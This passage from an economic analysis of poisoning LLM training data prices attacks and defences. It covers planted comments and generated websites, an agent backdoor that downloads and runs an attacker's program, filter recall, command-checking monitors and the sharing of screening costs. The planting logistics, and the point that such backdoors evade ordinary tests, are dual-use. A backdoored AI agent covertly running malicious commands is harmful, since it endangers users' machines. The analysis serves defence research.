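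Attacker's cost = $2,000 + (250/0.04) × $0.01 ≈ $2,063

The fixed cost makes up 97% of the total, so a filter raises the attacker's cost less than its recall suggests. A filter with 90% recall forces the attacker to post ten times as many comments but raises the total by only 27%, to about $2,630. With 99% recall, the total is about $8,300. An attacker who posts by hand needs no software, so the total rises in proportion to the number of comments, from $7,900 to $79,000 at 90% recall. An AI coding agent could make the fixed cost much smaller, but then the whole campaign would cost very little.

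On the defending side, suppose a developer is training the largest Olmo 3 model on the Dolma 3 mix. Running a small classifier over the mix costs $1,600. If the classifier wrongly removes 0.1% of the text, replacing it at $1 per million tokens would cost $5,900. Nobody has published the cost of building a filter for unknown poison, but tuning FineWeb's ordinary filters took about $160,000 of computing, so that figure can stand in for G. Retraining would cost $2.75 million, so a 1% chance of having to retrain adds an expected loss of $27,500.

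Building the filter is therefore the defender's largest cost, unless the developer thinks an attack is likely or counts the harm to users.

### Planting half a million generated pages

The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted took about 500,000 short documents, or 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. Suppose an attacker generates them, publishes them on new websites, and faces filters like FineWeb's. If 13% of crawled pages survive, the crawler has to collect 3.85 million pages. At the rate at which Common Crawl collected pages from the Nepenthes maze, this would take about 7,800 websites for six months, and each crawled page would cost 8.4 cents:

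Attacker's cost = $2,000 + (500,000/0.13) × $0.084 ≈ $325,000

Nearly all of this cost is for websites, since the text costs under $4,000. The total would fall to about $78,000 if crawlers fetched as many pages from each site as from the two run by Iocaine's developer.

A filter with 90% recall makes much more difference here. An attacker would have to spend another $2.9 million to make up for the documents it removes, compared with $567 in the comment campaign. If the attacker didn't know about the filter, 50,000 documents would get through. In the one run with that many documents on the largest model, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries on only 0.8% of prompts, though that run used the rare trigger.

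The developer's processing costs are low because the corpus is small. Running a small classifier over it would cost $27, and having a 32-billion-parameter judge read all of it and give short answers would cost $8,700. Retraining a 4-billion-parameter model on the corpus would cost less than using the judge, at around $6,000, if the cost is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. The larger loss would come from whatever the attacker's program did on users' machines.

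This estimate assumes the developer trains on every document that passes the filters. If the 100 billion tokens are a random sample of FineWeb's 15 trillion, only one document in 150 is included, so the attacker would need to get 75 million documents into FineWeb, which would cost about $48 million. The comment campaign is easier to scale up. With Dolma 3's filters, getting 250 comments into such a sample would take about 940,000 posts, which software could make for $9,400.

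### What changes if the corpus grows tenfold

| Term | Comments, Dolma 3 mix | Corpus ten times larger | Generated pages, 100 billion tokens | Corpus ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's fixed cost | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Attacker's attempts | $63 | $63 | $323,000 | $323,000 to $3.2 million |
| Running a small classifier | $1,600 | $16,000 | $27 | $270 |
| Good text lost | $5,900 | $59,000 | $100 | $1,000 |
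| Building the filter | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Retraining a model of the same size | $2.75 million | $27.5 million | $6,000 | $60,000 |

All the prices are assumed, and the survival rates behind them are simulated. The attacker's costs in the comment columns stay the same because Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough across a more than twentyfold range of corpus sizes. That range ended at 260 billion tokens, so applying the result to the Dolma 3 mix is an extrapolation. The existing runs don't show whether the agent backdoor needs a fixed number of documents or a percentage. For the generated pages, the lower figure assumes a fixed number, and the higher one assumes a percentage.

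This difference in growth is the main argument that attackers have the advantage. Another is that one campaign can reach many developers, since they draw on the same crawl. The 6,300 comments that get 250 documents past Dolma 3's filters would leave about 690 documents in a corpus filtered like C4, 390 in one filtered like FineWeb, and only about nine in one filtered like DCLM. The attacker pays for the campaign once, but each developer pays separately to find the documents.

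A larger corpus costs more to screen, but it also costs more to train on, which weakens the growth argument. Developers who can afford to train on a larger corpus can also afford to screen it. Running the classifier costs about 0.06% as much as training the largest Olmo 3, and this share stays the same if only the corpus grows. If the corpus and the model both grow tenfold, training costs a hundred times as much and the classifier's share falls to 0.006%.

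Defenders can't easily afford to have people review the documents flagged as poisoned. If a dataset grows from ten billion documents to a hundred billion, the same 250 poisoned documents are mixed in with ten times as many false alarms, and the cost of reviewing them all rises from $2.5 million to $25 million.

### Why a cheap attack may still be a bad bargain

An attacker can't tell whether a campaign has worked until someone trains and releases a model. The $63 estimate assumes that nothing goes wrong, and nine documents in a corpus filtered like DCLM would probably have no effect. If one campaign in ten succeeds, the expected cost per success is about $20,600 for the comments and $3.2 million for the generated pages.

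The wait can last years. Dolma 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, and the Olmo 3 models came out more than two years later. During that time, an attacker can't correct a mistake or learn which wording works, and the target may no longer matter.

Post-training can also remove much of the effect the attacker paid for. Suppose someone wants models to favour Boeing and aims for about 500,000 poisoned tokens. In comments of 50 tokens, that takes about 250,000 posts, which would cost $2,500 using software. That dose shifted the largest model Graf and colleagues trained by 11 percentage points, but only about two points of the shift remained after post-training.

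Misleading an AI search tool is easier than poisoning a model's training data. A Reddit group's joke about Donald Trump appeared as fact in DuckDuckGo's AI summary without a model having to train on it first. At the prices used here, a post costs between one cent and $1.25, and its author can check the result and try again the same day. Poisoning still has an advantage for someone who wants a hidden or lasting effect, but the search tool is probably the better target for ordinary propaganda or a prank.

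An attacker who wants something more useful than gibberish has to plant far more text. The agent backdoor in the worked case took 2,000 times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor, even though the agent had to learn only one fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to each machine, or make a coding agent add subtle flaws suited to each program it edits.

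### Does this explain why known attacks are so rare?

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. They suggested this might be partly because earlier research assumed an attacker could already change the training data and ignored how. That explanation is weaker now, because researchers have since published several ways to insert poisoned data and estimated their success rates.

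The outcome depends on each side's incentives as well as its costs. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, models a contest in which the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Each side compares the cost of effort with what it gains by winning. If the attacker's ratio of cost to benefit is higher than the defender's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to do everything possible while the attacker keeps attacking.

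By this reasoning, a low price doesn't give attackers the advantage if they have little to gain. A gibberish backdoor brings in no money by itself, so few people would pay even $2,000 for a small chance of planting one. Control over a widely used agent could be worth millions to a criminal group or a government, which would have the motive and the money for the larger attack. Varian's model fits poisoning only loosely, because it assumes that one side's effort cancels the other's, whereas a filter multiplies the number of documents an attacker must plant.

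Spam is an attack that makes money. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion, roughly 100 times as much. Spammers only need to earn enough to cover their own costs, however much damage they cause. Poisoning could also become common if someone found a reliable way to make money from it.

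Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, even if attackers have little incentive to carry them out. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned never produced the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on versions of the test tasks without the trigger. A developer running normal tests would be unlikely to find such a backdoor.

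### How much should a developer spend?

The Gordon–Loeb model, a standard tool in the economics of security, gives a rough ceiling. A company starts with a probability v of a breach that would cost it L, so its expected loss is vL. Spending more lowers the probability, but each extra dollar buys less protection than the last. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains that, for two broad classes of such curves, the best amount to spend is never more than:

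vL/e ≈ 37% of the expected loss

With a 1% chance of having to retrain the largest Olmo 3, the expected loss is $27,500. The ceiling is that loss divided by e (about 2.718), or about $10,100. Running an existing classifier costs $1,600, which is below the ceiling. Building a new filter costs $160,000, which is above it unless the developer puts the chance of having to retrain at about 16% or higher.

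The answer changes if the calculation includes losses to other people, as a later version of the model does. Suppose a backdoor would also cause $100 million of harm to users. At the same 1% chance, the expected loss is just over $1 million and the ceiling is about $378,000. Building the filter may then benefit society overall, even though the developer would lose money on it.

The model also implies that it isn't always worth spending the most money on the most vulnerable part of a system, because some weaknesses are too expensive to fix. A developer might reasonably deal with comments first, because a simple rule works there, and spend less on attackers' own websites until someone finds a better defence.

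The 37% rule may not hold for poison filters, however. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that the rule can fail when its assumptions about the curve don't hold, and poisoning could break them because it takes a threshold number of documents to work. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents, a filter with 50% recall leaves 1,250 and one with 80% recall leaves 500, both more than enough for the gibberish backdoor. Recall has to reach 96% to leave only 100, the number that failed in experiments. Most of the protection could therefore come from the last part of the spending.

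### Checking an agent's commands instead

A backdoored agent does its damage only when it runs a harmful command, so its operator can check commands instead of documents. Hu and colleagues suggest several ways to do this:

- Run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and give it only the access it needs.
- Allow only commands on an approved list, or ask a person to confirm risky ones.
- Have a classifier examine each command before it runs.

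They don't price any of these. If a small model reads 1,000 tokens per command at $1 per million tokens, each check costs a tenth of a cent. Having a 32-billion-parameter judge read the whole Dolma 3 mix would cost $510,000, as much as 510 million of these checks.

| Commands run per day | Cost of checks per day | Time until checks cost as much as reading the Dolma 3 mix |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 | 140 years |
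| 1 million | $1,000 | 17 months |
| 100 million | $100,000 | 5 days |

Whether it is cheaper to screen the training data or check the agent's commands depends on how much people use the agent. For a small company using someone else's model, checking commands is far cheaper and may be the only option, since the company can't screen the training data. For a very popular agent, screening the data once would cost less than checking commands for a week. But the agent's operator should also have more income to pay for the checks, and could use simple rules to clear most commands without a model.

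Asking a person to confirm a command costs about four cents if it takes ten seconds of their time at $15 an hour, some 40 times as much as the automated check. Asking about 1% of a million daily commands would cost around $420 a day. That cost would fall on users, whose work would be interrupted, and people who see too many warnings may start approving everything.

Limited evidence suggests that a small model can recognise the kind of command used in this attack. Hu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the malicious commands their agents produced. It judged that 98.5% of the commands from the ordinary trigger and 93.7% from the rare trigger would download and run the attacker's program. However, judging whether a command would work is easier than deciding whether to block it. Legitimate software often installs itself in a similar way, and the test didn't measure false alarms.

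Command checks have wider uses than a poison filter because they also guard against ordinary mistakes and malicious instructions that an agent reads on a web page. But they can't stop a model from favouring Boeing or producing gibberish, and they would miss a flaw hidden in a thousand lines of new code. An operator who gives an agent access to valuable systems still has good reason to pay for command checks first, whatever the developer has done to the training data.

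### Who pays for clean data?

An agent's operator and users bear most of the costs of checking it and also benefit from it, while the costs of keeping the web clean fall largely on people who get nothing from the developers.

Site owners bear part of the cost of defense. Suppose an attacker needs 6,300 comments to stay up and only one in ten does. The attacker has to post 63,000, and owners have to delete about 56,700 of them. At half a minute each and $15 an hour, the deletions take around $7,100 of the owners' time, while the attacker spends $630 on posting. Spam blockers would do much of this work more cheaply. Still, each comment an owner deletes is one fewer for a developer to filter out, and the developer pays nothing for it.

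Wikipedia's volunteers provide a similar service. The HelloFresh benchmark's figures come to about 9,700 reverted edits a day on the English edition. If each reversion took a person one minute, the work would be worth roughly $890,000 a year at $15 an hour. This estimate includes reversions made by bots, but it leaves out the time people spend reading edits that turn out to be fine.

Common Crawl pays to collect the data. Its expenses were $170,140 in 2022, $600,149 in 2023 and $1,326,638 in 2024, according to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, which draws on US tax filings. The 2024 total is about half the cost of training the largest Olmo 3 model. *Financing Common Crawl* found that the foundation of Common Crawl's president, Gilad Elbaz, gave about $4 million between 2007 and 2022, and that the only other contributor in that period was Microsoft, which gave $155,000.

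AI companies have since begun to contribute to Common Crawl. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The two gifts made up about 39% of Common Crawl's revenue that year ($1,297,813), based on the tax filing published by Candid, which collects data on non-profits.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), describes recent donations from AI companies and others as a small fraction of its operating needs. That is hard to reconcile with 2023, when the two gifts equalled 83% of its reported expenses. PPC Land also reports Skrenta's estimate that running the archive costs "millions of dollars", more than the filings show for any of these years. Donated services might explain the gap, since they may not appear as expenses.

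Common Crawl could screen pages once for everyone, but it could afford only an inexpensive method. A release holds roughly two trillion tokens of text. Running a small classifier over it would cost about $540, or $6,500 a year for monthly releases. Screening every release with a 32-billion-parameter judge model would cost about $2.1 million a year, more than the organisation spent in all of 2024.

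Common Crawl also can't easily clean up old releases. Skrenta explains that editing the archive files after publication would break their integrity, so staff leave unwanted addresses out of later crawls and hide them in the search tools. If someone discovers poison in an old release, every developer who uses that release has to remove it separately.

Developers could share the cost of a good filter, but each has a reason to let others pay. Suppose 20 developers each expect to lose $27,500 to poisoning, and building and running a shared filter costs $161,600. Together they expect to lose $550,000, so they could spend about $202,000 even under the 37% ceiling, which is more than the filter costs. But no single developer would build the filter to avoid a $27,500 loss. Varian shows that when security depends on the total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the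 work and the others free ride, which leaves less protection than everyone would want. Publishing the filter would also let attackers test their text against it.

Site moderation is closer to what Varian calls the weakest-link case, in which security depends on whoever makes the least effort. A Common Crawl release holds about 17 million pages where anyone can comment. If the owners of 99% of them moderated perfectly, the remaining 170,000 pages would still be 27 times as many as a small attack needs. Paying or persuading most owners to moderate better would therefore do little to protect developers.

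In the total-effort case, Varian finds that the party who can prevent a failure most cheaply should bear the costs the failure imposes on others. For planted comments, that is probably the developer, because one change to an extraction program covers every site. In the weakest-link case, making people pay for any failure isn't enough, and the law has to set a standard of care that each party must meet. One such standard could require developers to remove comments or filter them separately. Rao and Reiley warn that proposals against spam may overlook how well spammers adapt. Attackers could similarly adapt to a rule about comments by moving to their own websites for about $100 more.
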